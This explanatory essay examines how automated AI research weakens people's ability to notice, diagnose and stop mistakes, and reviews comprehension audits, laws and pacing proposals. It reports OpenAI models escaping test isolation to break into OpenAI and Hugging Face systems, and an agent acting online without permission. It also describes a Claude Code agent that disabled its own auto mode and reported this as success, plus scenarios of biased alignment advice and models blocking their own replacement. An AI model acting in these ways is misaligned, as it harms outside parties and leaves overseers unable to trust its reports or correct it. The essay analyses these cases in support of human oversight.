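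Comparing agents to compilers works only if people can trust the layer they no longer inspect. A compiler, the program that translates code into processor instructions, follows the published rules of a language, so it doesn't have to guess what the programmer wanted, and specialists can fix its bugs. An agent has to interpret a request in ordinary language and may choose a different method each time. Mitchell and colleagues give a related answer to the suggestion that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person is supposed to authorise. The comparison with compilers will become stronger for any task where agents become as predictable as compilers or their results become easy to check.

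Another reply is that people who direct agents need different skills from people who write code, and may develop them on the job. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines which skills matter in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A Claude model rated how much each user seemed to know about the task and whether the session succeeded. Under the strictest definition of success, which required firm evidence such as passing tests, novices succeeded in 15% of sessions and users at the intermediate level and above in 28% to 33%. Knowledge of the subject seemed to matter more than a background in programming. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

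Knowledge was especially useful when something went wrong. Experts still reached verified success in 15% of sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, while everyone else did so in 5% to 7%.

These results suggest that some coding skills can fade without much harm, as long as people understand the problem they are trying to solve. Most of the benefit came from being competent, and being an expert added only a little more. But Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, so some users may have looked more expert because their sessions went smoothly. Passing tests also doesn't show that the user would have noticed a subtle fault. The study measured how sessions ended but not what people learned, so it can't show whether directing agents builds the knowledge needed to do it well.

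Experts, the people best able to judge the work, also let Claude do more of it between instructions. A typical instruction from an expert set off 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice.

A third reply is that the effect on learning depends on how people use AI. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and found six patterns of use.

| How programmers used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
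|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

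Programmers who asked AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything to it, and scored 26 percentage points higher. If the way they used AI caused the difference, asking about concepts would help programmers learn more for very little extra time. But the groups were tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more capable or more curious.

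Better-designed tools may also help. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compared an AI learning environment with a plain AI assistant and found that people learned more in the short term with the learning environment, by 0.56 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 1.05). This supports the view that design matters, but both groups used AI, so it does not show that either group learned more than it would have without AI.

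People may not choose the approach that teaches them most, especially on a deadline. In early trials of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, between a quarter and a third of the programmers assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and stricter instructions did not stop it. In the main study, some participants who had used AI later said they felt "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to the library. A new engineer who delegates everything lacks the knowledge that experienced engineers gained before agents arrived, and may not find out what is missing until an agent fails.

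## Why it becomes harder to step in

To limit the damage when an agent makes a serious mistake, people have to notice that something is wrong, diagnose the cause, decide what to do and act on the decision, and then the action has to work. The intervention fails if any of these steps fails.

### A chain with a deadline

Suppose an agent edits the program that selects training data for a new model. By mistake, the program starts discarding examples in which an assistant admits that it doesn't know something, so the model will learn to guess. Fixing this is fairly cheap while the model is still training. Once other teams have built on the finished model, they will have to redo their work too. The people supervising the agent will be in time only if

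t(notice) + t(diagnose) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(take effect) < T

Each *t* is the delay at one step, and *T* is the time from the mistake until the harm becomes hard to reverse.

If training takes ten days and other teams start using the model as soon as it ends, *T* is ten days. Suppose people need three days to notice the problem, two to diagnose it, one to decide, and half a day to stop the run and confirm that it has stopped. They finish after six and a half days, three and a half days before training would have ended. If agents then find a way to train the model in five days, and people still need six and a half, they will finish a day and a half too late.

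They could still meet the new deadline by stopping the run first and diagnosing the problem afterwards, which would take four and a half days. But they would have to be willing to stop an expensive run on a suspicion and have some idea of which run to stop.

Each step can also fail outright. Suppose people notice 90% of serious mistakes in time. They correctly diagnose 80% of those they notice, decide to intervene in 80% of the cases they diagnose, and succeed in stopping the work in 95% of the cases where they decide to. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is

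0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 0.55

These invented figures are conditional probabilities, so each applies only to cases where the earlier steps succeeded. A stop button that never failed would raise the overall chance of stopping a serious mistake from 55% to only 58%, while improving diagnosis from 80% to 95% would raise it to 65%. A company can therefore have a stop button that almost always works and still fail to stop nearly half of its serious mistakes.

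### Faster work leaves less time

In Karpathy's small research loop, an agent runs about twelve experiments an hour. If the scoring code contains an error that nobody notices for eight hours, 96 experiments have unreliable results. If fifty agents share the code, the total is 4,800. The agents will also have used those results to choose later experiments, so correcting the scores doesn't undo those choices.

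Faster research also means that more happens during a delay of the same length. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, a fault that goes unnoticed for two months now spans as much progress as four months used to. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, safety researcher Paul Christiano (2026) suggests that if AI took over all AI research, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. At a steady pace, a seven-week delay would then span more than two years of progress at the old speed. Christiano is very unsure when full automation might arrive, and says it could take anywhere from several months to several years.

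Some parts of research still leave people time to intervene. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam writes that AI has made coding dramatically faster but other bottlenecks remain, such as interpreting ambiguous experiments, deciding when to scale something up and waiting for large experiments to finish. A training run that lasts weeks gives people days to react. People lose this time first in small experiments. A single mistake there usually matters less, but the results help people decide what goes into the large runs.

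### Asking the AI what went wrong

AI can make diagnosis much faster. Claude took about two hours to find the cause of the crashing training jobs described earlier, a task that would normally have taken days. OpenAI reports that its staff find coding agents excellent at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Its researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for getting help from other teams, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people.

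The drawback is that people who rarely diagnose faults themselves, and whose skills may have faded, come to depend on the AI's explanation. One Anthropic employee reported not having written any code for about five months. Another, quoted earlier about days when everything breaks, admitted to not understanding why. Anthropic chose to publish these individual remarks, so they don't show how common such experiences are.

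This dependence matters most when the model that explains a fault also caused it. In the training-data case, the agent might have discarded the examples because it misread an instruction to remove unhelpful answers. Another copy of the same model could misread the instruction in the same way and report that the program works as intended.

Selsam, who has worked at OpenAI for almost five years, says that models may already be close to systematically biasing their advice on alignment because of preferences about how a supervisor will react or how developers will train future models. Selsam also says that human researchers are becoming less able, and less willing, to take "true ownership" of work that models drive. Both claims are testimony. The claim about researchers deserves some weight because Selsam can see how colleagues work, but the claim about biased advice is a fear about something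 that is hard for anyone to observe.

Engineers can sometimes test an AI's explanation instead of trusting it. Claude attributed the crashes to a debugging flag, and an engineer could switch the flag on and off to see whether the crashes came and went with it. An explanation is harder to test when the problem is that a model has become slightly less honest. Each proposed cause might need a separate training run, and the engineers would need a good measure of honesty to compare the results. As Lermen points out, even a correct warning that a model is misaligned doesn't explain the problem or how to fix it.

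A company that suspects a problem with its best model also has to decide whether to keep using that model in the investigation. Relying on an older model or on people alone avoids the risk that the suspect model will compromise the investigation, but it makes the diagnosis slower.

### When a flaw gets into a trained model

Engineers can often repair ordinary software by restoring the previous version. But if a faulty program selected data that a model has already been trained on, restoring the program doesn't change the model. Training adjusts billions of numbers together, and engineers generally can't find and reset the ones responsible for an unwanted behavior. They have to correct it with further training or retrain from a copy saved before the mistake.

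How much work the engineers lose depends on whether they can tell when the fault began. Suppose they save a copy of the model at the end of each day of training. Faulty data enters on day 12, and they stop the run at the end of day 20. If they know when the fault began, they can go back to the copy from day 11 and lose nine days of training. If they don't, the only copy they can be sure of is the untrained model, and they lose all 20 days.

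Fixing a flawed model takes more work if it has already helped build another. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, wrote training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. If a model with a hidden flaw did the same job, deleting that model would not remove what the other had learned from it. The company would have to trace every dataset, test and model that the flawed model had contributed to. A flaw that takes three months to find may have spread to several of these by then.

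### The rising cost of a stop

Stopping agents becomes more disruptive as they do more of the work. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent use, used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on them, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth were using more than $7,000. Stopping the agents would once have interrupted a few coding sessions, but now it halts much of a researcher's day. A researcher who hasn't written code for five months can't easily continue the work by hand.

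A higher cost also means that people want stronger evidence before they stop. Let *p* be the probability that a suspected fault is real, *C* the cost of stopping and *H* the harm that stopping would prevent if the fault is real. Stopping is worth it on average when

p > C / H

Suppose a stop would prevent $10 million of harm if a suspected problem is real. If the stop costs $200,000, a 2% chance that the problem is real is enough to justify it, but if the stop costs $1 million, the chance has to reach 10%. As stops become more expensive, it is harder to justify stopping first and diagnosing later, and the extra time people spend investigating counts against the deadline.

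The harm from a mistake can also grow, and if it grows as fast as the cost of stopping, the threshold for stopping stays the same. But the company pays the whole cost of a stop, while much of the harm may fall on other people, so a company that counts only its own losses will wait too long to stop.

Competition also makes it harder to stop, since a company that does may lose its lead. Some people also think that stopping could be dangerous. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who sees the need for defences against other AI systems as the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Pachocki also warns that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". The argument supports continuing work that improves defences, but it is a much weaker reason to keep running a model that a company has just found to be unsafe, since people may need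 defending from that model too.

### Fewer people who can object

Chan and colleagues warn that if automation leaves far fewer human researchers, a handful of people could end up making decisions about dangerous capabilities, with few checks from inside or outside the company. The company would also lose many of the people who might have noticed a problem and spoken up. If each person on a project independently has a 20% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 89% with ten people (1 − 0.8^10) and 36% with two. Colleagues tend to share assumptions and influence each other, so ten people give less protection than this suggests, but still more than two.

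People also learn about each other's work by helping with it. One Anthropic employee described office life as a "gift economy of small favors", such as getting a colleague's script to run. Claude does these favours faster, but the employee called each one it does "a lost bid for human collaboration". A colleague who helps with a script learns something about the experiment and might later recognise a problem in it. This too is one person's account, though it is consistent with the quieter help channel at OpenAI.

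To object effectively, a person needs enough knowledge to be taken seriously and enough authority that others have to listen. Some researchers object by resigning. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at Anthropic and OpenAI for three years, resigned in September over concerns that AI companies were not acting responsibly. A resignation can draw public attention, but it leaves one fewer person inside the company to question later decisions. Christiano, by contrast, joined OpenAI's nonprofit board that month, where the Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company manages risk. A board member has more authority than most researchers but sees less of the daily work, and so depends on others to report problems.

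Fewer decision-makers can also make it easier to step in. One engineer with clear authority can stop a run in a minute, while a committee may need a week to agree. A company can still benefit from having more people involved if many can raise an alarm and only one has to agree to a temporary stop.

### OpenAI's stops in July and August 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI carried out several large stops in response to a security incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that during cybersecurity tests, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

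| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | One OpenAI team sees an agent communicating and using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team opens an incident and starts repairs |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the affected service; unauthorised activity resumes the same day |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses a break-in |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping test runs |
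| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the break-in and shuts down the container service used for training |
| 7 August | OpenAI places further restrictions on Astra, a model it has not yet released |

One team saw signs of the problem in May, about seven weeks before the alert on 19 July, but the leaders of the July response did not know how significant those signs were. Their first repair addressed the outage and some security weaknesses, but the problem soon returned because they had not yet understood its full extent. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI missed multiple chances to spot the activity. OpenAI's own timeline supports this, since Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in three days before the alert.

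Within about a day of the alert, OpenAI shut down the container service, which provides separate environments for running programs. It isolated the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the model mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The computing power used for this kind of training fell sharply while teams adapted to a more restricted environment.

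The stop was large, and it shows that a leading company can interrupt important training when it has a strong enough reason. But this reason was unusually strong, because models had broken into another company's systems and the break-in was already public. A subtle flaw in training data would put much less pressure on managers to act.

Some of OpenAI's research continued despite the pause. Some paused work resumed under stronger controls, while other work remained paused. Most of the Astra training experiments between 20 July and 6 August tested safety and security improvements. On 7 August, early evidence that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities led OpenAI to require more secure environments for that model. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85%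 of the decline.

These percentages imply that Astra had accounted for about a quarter of the computing in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed. If the original total is set at 100 units, Astra's use fell from about 25 units to 10, and the other models' use rose from about 75 to 87. The total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with researchers moving some of their work to other models, and some researchers described doing so.

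The restrictions were supposed to make work with Astra more secure, so the shift to less capable models doesn't mean they failed. It may have made the work safer. The figures cover only one week and one kind of training, and they measure computing power, not scientific progress. But they show no sign that the August restrictions slowed OpenAI's research as a whole.

### One agent, one project or a whole research programme

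The August figures show why it matters what a company stops. Stopping one agent may take seconds, but other agents can continue its task or use its files. Stopping a model affects every agent that runs on it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a model designed for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. Researchers could still work with other models during the pause. OpenAI added new tests, monitored whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

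To stop a project, people have to find all its agents, scheduled jobs and automatic restarts, and prevent another team from unknowingly carrying on the work. Stopping it frees researchers and computers for other projects, which helps if only the original project was dangerous. If the concern is the overall pace of AI research, the company also has to decide what happens to the spare computing power. OpenAI says discussions about pacing should cover this.

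A company can pause its whole programme on its own, but other companies may continue. Anthropic argues that one company could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less than a joint pause because it would mainly change who leads. A meaningful pause would need several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead.

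Christiano also thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level requires national and international coordination, but says developers can do a lot alone, including slowing down. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026), Pachocki expects AI companies to slow development voluntarily for safety reasons. OpenAI's July pause makes this somewhat more believable, but it lasted two weeks and responded to a public incident. Giving up a lead for months over a danger that competitors dispute would be a much bigger sacrifice.

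### Can people just roll the software back?

One could object that automated research should be easier to correct than human research. A company can pause an agent mid-task, copy its files and resume later. It can also rerun an experiment from a saved point with one thing changed, which makes problems easier to diagnose. Engineers can replace a hundred copies of a faulty model with an earlier version in one afternoon, but nobody can make a hundred researchers unlearn a bad method that way.

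This is an advantage as long as the damage stays within systems that the company controls and the company has complete records from before the fault. A bad edit to a small training program usually meets both conditions. Engineers can restore the old file, delete the affected results and rerun the experiments. Even a long delay may waste only computing time, so *T*, the time until the harm becomes hard to reverse, is long.

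Rolling back is less useful when other work depends on the faulty version or the fault's effects have spread outside the company. OpenAI could rebuild its own service, but its agents had already obtained some private data from Hugging Face, which a rebuild could not undo. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies that others have downloaded. Engineers also have to know which saved version is safe to return to, and none is safe if the fault began before the oldest one was saved.

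In the most extreme case, the system itself prevents the rollback. Lermen writes that developers today can expect to be able to revert to an earlier model, retrain or pause. A misaligned system far more capable than people might hide its intentions and prevent its own replacement, leaving it unclear whether any of these options remained. OpenAI regained control and isolated the model in the July incident, so the incident is not evidence that current models can do this. Christiano nevertheless sees a meaningful near-term risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, which he estimates at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He describes these figures as personal beliefs and does not claim to have a model that produces precise estimates.

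## Ways to keep people able to understand and decide

To stop harmful work in time, a company needs people who understand the work and have the authority to interrupt it. Some proposals would test whether a company still has such people. Others would change the tools and routines that weaken their understanding, or would make human control a legal requirement.

### Comprehension audits

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits. These oral examinations would test whether the team responsible for a piece of AI research can explain what it made, whereas other audits examine a model or a company's procedures. If the team failed, work that depends on the research would stop.

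An audit covers one "contribution", a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new dataset or a finished experiment. A contribution may include hundreds of pull requests. The people who directed the work and accepted its results have to answer for all of it, even if agents did nearly everything.

Auditors choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as little human review. They study the code and decision records before telling the team about the audit, and they give too little notice for the team to learn the work from scratch. In the meeting, which lasts about ninety minutes, the team may use AI tools to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers.

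How much the team has to know depends on the subject.

| Tier | Subjects | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, how the work proceeded | Detailed answers, including why they made the main choices and how the work can fail |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | A good grasp of the results and of any anomalies |
| Limited | The model's internal workings, root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field as a whole understands |

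For each important point, at least one responsible person must be able to answer the audit's questions, but nobody has to know everything. In the earlier invented case, the team that misunderstood how its program handled unfinished experiments could describe the overall design well, so only a follow-up question would reveal the gap. In a second invented case, a team took a shortcut to meet a deadline but could explain exactly what it had put off and why. This team passes because the audit grades understanding, not the quality of the research.

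A team can pass the audit, pass with conditions, or fail. A conditional pass suits a gap in a minor part, or knowledge that the team lost when someone left. If a team has even one critical gap, it fails and pauses development. The company may not release any system that depends on the team's contribution, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. The team can appeal, but the pause continues during the appeal. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its authority to release systems and has to roll back affected releases.

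The pause is the main difference from the metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed. With metrics alone, a company can record that review time per line has fallen by two thirds without having decided what to do about it.

### How many audits are enough

Auditors can examine only a sample. Let *p* be the share of contributions whose teams would fail. A randomly chosen contribution passes with probability 1 − *p*. If the auditors choose *n* contributions at random from a large number, all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one failure is

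1 − (1 − p)^n

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17 ≈ 0.992). Sixteen would fall just short of 99%. Bodkin and colleagues suggest 17 as a modest budget for three months. If the failure rate is lower, reaching the same chance takes more audits.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
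|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These figures assume that an audit always exposes a lack of understanding. If auditors notice only half of the failures, the rate they detect falls from 25% to 12.5%, and 17 audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one. Even if all 17 teams pass, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 16%, by the same 5% standard used earlier for safety tests.

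Random audits are good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding but poor at finding a single dangerous case. If one contribution in a thousand is both important and badly understood, 17 random audits have less than a 2% chance of selecting such a contribution. To find these cases, auditors have to rely on warning signs and on knowing which systems matter most.

### Cost, cramming and pressure to pass

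Nobody has yet run a comprehension audit at a leading AI company, and Bodkin and colleagues call their grading rules immature. They propose a three-month pilot of 22 audits, with no power to stop work. It would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the auditors' training and access. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic's researchers paid the human participants in their August study, that is about $170,000, which is little for a company that spends billions on computing. The company would lose more later, when a failed audit delays a release.

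The pilot would measure whether auditors agree with each other at least 90% of the time and whether the meetings fit the schedule. It might not show whether the audits work. If auditors found few gaps, the staff might understand their work well, or the questions might be too easy. The pilot could test this by also auditing some people on another team's project after they had studied it for only a few days. If they passed too, the audit would be measuring how well people had prepared rather than how well they understood the work.

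Such preparation is the obvious way to cheat. To prevent it, Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, unexpected follow-up questions and records from the time of the work. But an agent can write a good briefing in minutes, so a team can now prepare more in a few days than it once could. Cramming does leave someone understanding the system, but too late to inform the decision to accept the work. A team that crams for one project in fifty also still doesn't understand the other forty-nine.

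The audits could also make researchers scapegoats for a workload their managers chose. To prevent this, the proposal makes understanding a collective duty and forbids companies from using the results in performance reviews. That would protect researchers from formal punishment, but colleagues would still know whose project delayed the release. Bodkin and colleagues also expect the prospect of an audit to make researchers check more carefully. The experiments with pilots described earlier only partly support this, since trying to make pilots accountable had no significant effect.

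Competition may be the hardest problem. A company that audits itself can lower the standard before an important release, and an outside auditor may depend on the company for money or access. There are only a few leading developers, so an auditor who loses one as a client has few others to work for. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want regulators to require the audits eventually. OpenAI and Anthropic have already agreed to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which would remove one practical obstacle. Neither has agreed to let evaluators test its staff's understanding.

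### A minimum level of understanding

The audits build on an earlier proposal by Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*. They define a "cognitive integrity threshold", the least a person must understand about a task for their oversight to mean anything. It consists of three abilities, and strength in one can't make up for the lack of another:

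- **Verification** is the ability to find what is wrong with an output that looks plausible. A researcher might ask whether a model's big gain in mathematics came from leaked test questions.
- **Reconstruction** is the ability to work out, under time pressure and without an AI summary, how the parts of a task fit together and which assumption failed.
- **Boundary awareness** is the ability to recognise that the evidence is too weak to continue, and to pass the decision to someone else.

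People can meet the threshold without being able to do all the work by hand. A programmer, for example, can forget a language's syntax but must still be able to reason about a program's assumptions and how it can fail. To test this, a company might insert a bug and ask the programmer to diagnose it without AI.

Lin and colleagues test a person's abilities, whereas Bodkin and colleagues test a team's knowledge of a particular piece of work, so the results could differ. An engineer who is expert at diagnosing inserted bugs might know nothing about the data filter that an agent wrote last week, and a team might be able to explain its filter fully but be unable to work out why an unfamiliar system failed.

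Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold, because AI hides the decline until something unusual happens. They give arguments but no measurements of their own, and they don't say where the threshold lies for any particular job. The conflicting studies of doctors described earlier don't settle the matter. But even a slow decline would be a reason to test people without AI, if AI conceals it.

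If the person responsible can't reach the minimum, Lin and colleagues say the company should redesign the work, narrow the person's role or give the responsibility to someone who can. Keeping the same person as a nominal approver would leave them to take the blame for decisions they can't judge. Lin and colleagues also warn that the checks can become a formality. If an engineer must type a reason before every approval but the company rewards only speed, the engineer will soon paste in the same sentence each time. They suggest using such prompts only when a task is new, uncertain or important.

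### Changing the tools and the working day

An audit can show that people have stopped understanding their agents' work, but it doesn't change the working conditions that caused this. Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that oversight wears down the overseer, list measures for the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them, some of which are in the table.

| Measure | Problem it addresses | What it requires |
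|---|---|---|
| Record your own judgement before seeing the agent's | People settle on the first answer they see | A question the person can answer unaided |
| Ask for approval only before consequential actions | People tire of constant requests | A reliable list of such actions |
| Show related changes together when a unit of work is complete | People lose sight of how the changes fit together | Agents that stop at sensible points |
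| Plant known errors in the agent's output | Attention fades without anyone noticing | Realistic errors, and certainty that someone will remove them |
| Do some of the work regularly without AI | Skills fade | Paid time for slower work |
| Take breaks, rotate tasks and share long shifts | People get tired | Enough qualified staff |
| Keep reviewers separate from those who gain from approval | Reviewers feel pressure to approve | Managers who don't reward sheer output |

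Planted errors would help explain why engineers intervene less often. In the earlier example, an engineer who stepped in during eight of 100 sessions might have faced ten errors or twenty. If the engineer caught about 80% of planted errors, that would suggest ten real errors, while a catch rate of only 40% would suggest twenty. The estimate is accurate only to the extent that the planted errors resemble real ones.

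Mitchell and colleagues draw these measures from research on automation and human-computer interaction, and add a few of their own. They have not tested the whole set on people supervising agents. Some measures also have drawbacks. Recording how long each reviewer spends on a change is a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers who know about it can leave the page open while they do something else. Early evidence suggests that people dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, so if a company makes such a system optional, its busiest staff may switch it off.

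The economist Gabriel Unger and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan propose "white-box agents" in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026). These agents would show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties so that people can join in at intermediate steps. Unger and Narayanan ask readers to imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding agents had learned to produce only finished programs that no person can read, leaving programmers with no code to inspect or change. They argue that AI systems in many professions are closer to this than to today's coding agents, because developers lack records of how people do the work and can train only on the results.

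They also want agents that respond fast enough for a real conversation, since a person who waits twenty minutes for each answer is delegating rather than collaborating. Their essay proposes research and doesn't show that such agents would keep people in control. AISI's findings on hidden reasoning suggest that the steps an agent displays may not be the ones that led to its answer. Mitchell and colleagues add that explanations can make people trust an answer more without helping them understand it better.

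### Guiding research while it is under way

Most of these measures are ways to check an agent's work. *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a research agenda published online in June 2026, asks how people could steer the work as it develops. It distinguishes research with a known goal, such as making a program faster, from exploratory research, which follows a promising direction without a known destination. Exploratory research has no final test to pass, and one early mistake can invalidate all the research built on it. To guide it, a person needs to know which paths the agents tried, which they abandoned and which they never considered.

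The author once asked Claude Code to find ways of subverting its own "auto mode", and it reported success. Several exchanges later, the author became suspicious, searched the long record, and found that the agent had simply turned auto mode off. The author also noticed a habit of picking one of the agent's suggested next steps instead of thinking of another. They propose moving the "do something different" box from the bottom of the list to the top, a small change that would be easy to test.

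The agenda calls for experiments on such questions, including how many agents one researcher can manage and which summaries people interpret correctly. It reports no results yet. One reader objected that tools designed around the weaknesses of current models soon become obsolete. The author replied that the aim is to learn principles of good design, which agents could later use to build the tools themselves. This answer is reasonable for findings about human attention, which changes much more slowly than AI models, but weaker for findings about how agents fail.

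Another reader compared the researcher's new role to that of a journal editor, who can't read every experiment closely and relies on signals about where to look. The reader warned that people who step in only to suppress anomalies may also suppress discoveries, because a new theory often begins with results that don't fit the old one.

### What the law requires

A company can adopt all of these measures voluntarily and drop them when a competitor gets ahead. Legal requirements are harder to drop, but few laws deal with how companies use AI in their own research.

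Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, watch for automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. For certain uses of remote biometric identification, at least two qualified people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

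Article 14 generally doesn't cover agents that do AI research inside a company. That use isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and Article 2 exempts systems developed only for scientific research, as well as research and testing on a system before it goes on the market or into service. Bodkin and colleagues note that even where Article 14 applies, it doesn't specify well how much a person has to understand. Mitchell and colleagues add that such rules rarely take into account whether people can realistically do what is required of them.

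Some American state laws come closer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from models they use only internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state, normally every three months. The law doesn't require anyone to understand or approve an agent's research. New York and Illinois also passed AI safety laws in 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

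Laws in other industries do require people to be tested. In the United States, operators of nuclear reactors must pass an examination to get a licence. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that engineers understand reactors much better than anyone understands advanced AI models, which is why their audits don't require people to explain how a model works internally.

The 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing goes further than any of these laws by calling for human approval before an AI system improves itself, but it is not binding and doesn't define self-improvement. If only large training runs needed approval, a few people could consider each request carefully. But an agent like Karpathy's would need about a hundred approvals a night if the rule covered every edit that makes a training program faster.

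Such rules are hard to write. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but many doubted that anyone could define a useful limit. One researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying danger. For example, if a government banned agents from starting large training runs, a company could comply by having an employee press the button.

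In a speech on 30 November 2026, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The compact is still a proposal. If countries adopt it, its effect will depend largely on whether "control" means only the formal right to stop a system or also the knowledge to use that right well.

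### When a company reaches its own threshold

For now, the main limits on automated AI research are ones companies set for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company calls a voluntary framework, includes a threshold for when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

On 2 November 2026, the company told prospective investors that it might soon reach this threshold but had not found that any current model exceeded it, according to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), another report on DoNews. Eight days later, it said it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic bases the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". A document dated the day before states that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, "though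 this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both can be true, because the document is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

Acting on an expectation makes sense because evidence from finished models arrives late. According to 杨, Anthropic said in a filing that it had no plans to let Claude design and build future leading models by itself without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. It was considering changes to its policy to preserve human control. The statement carries more weight than a blog post because a false statement in such a filing can expose a company to lawsuits. But "no plans" describes an intention, which the company could later change.

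The promise also includes understanding, which a company can't demonstrate by showing that someone approved each step. Anthropic could use comprehension audits, or something like them, to show outsiders whether it is keeping this promise.

Anthropic can also revise the policy, and three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical piece in the newsletter Tech Trenches, contends that the first version, from 2023, contained one commitment that truly bound the company, to pause if its models outran its ability to keep them safe, and that Anthropic later dropped it. A threshold gives outsiders little assurance if the company can redefine it as it gets close, although revisions can also improve a policy by correcting early mistakes.

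### Proposals to slow the pace

Other proposals would limit the pace of AI research, giving people more time at every step. Bodkin and colleagues describe two from 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed checkpoints tied to what models can do. Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project proposed capping the computing power companies use for research on new capabilities, and requiring them to wait before using a new model for AI research.

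If the wait is three months, a model that a company finishes on 1 March could not help build its successor until 1 June. This lengthens *T*, the time people have before a mistake becomes hard to reverse, because a flaw in the new model could not spread to the next one during those months. The company would do its research with an older model in the meantime, and the better the new model was, the more this would slow the research. The wait would also achieve little if nobody used it to examine the new model.

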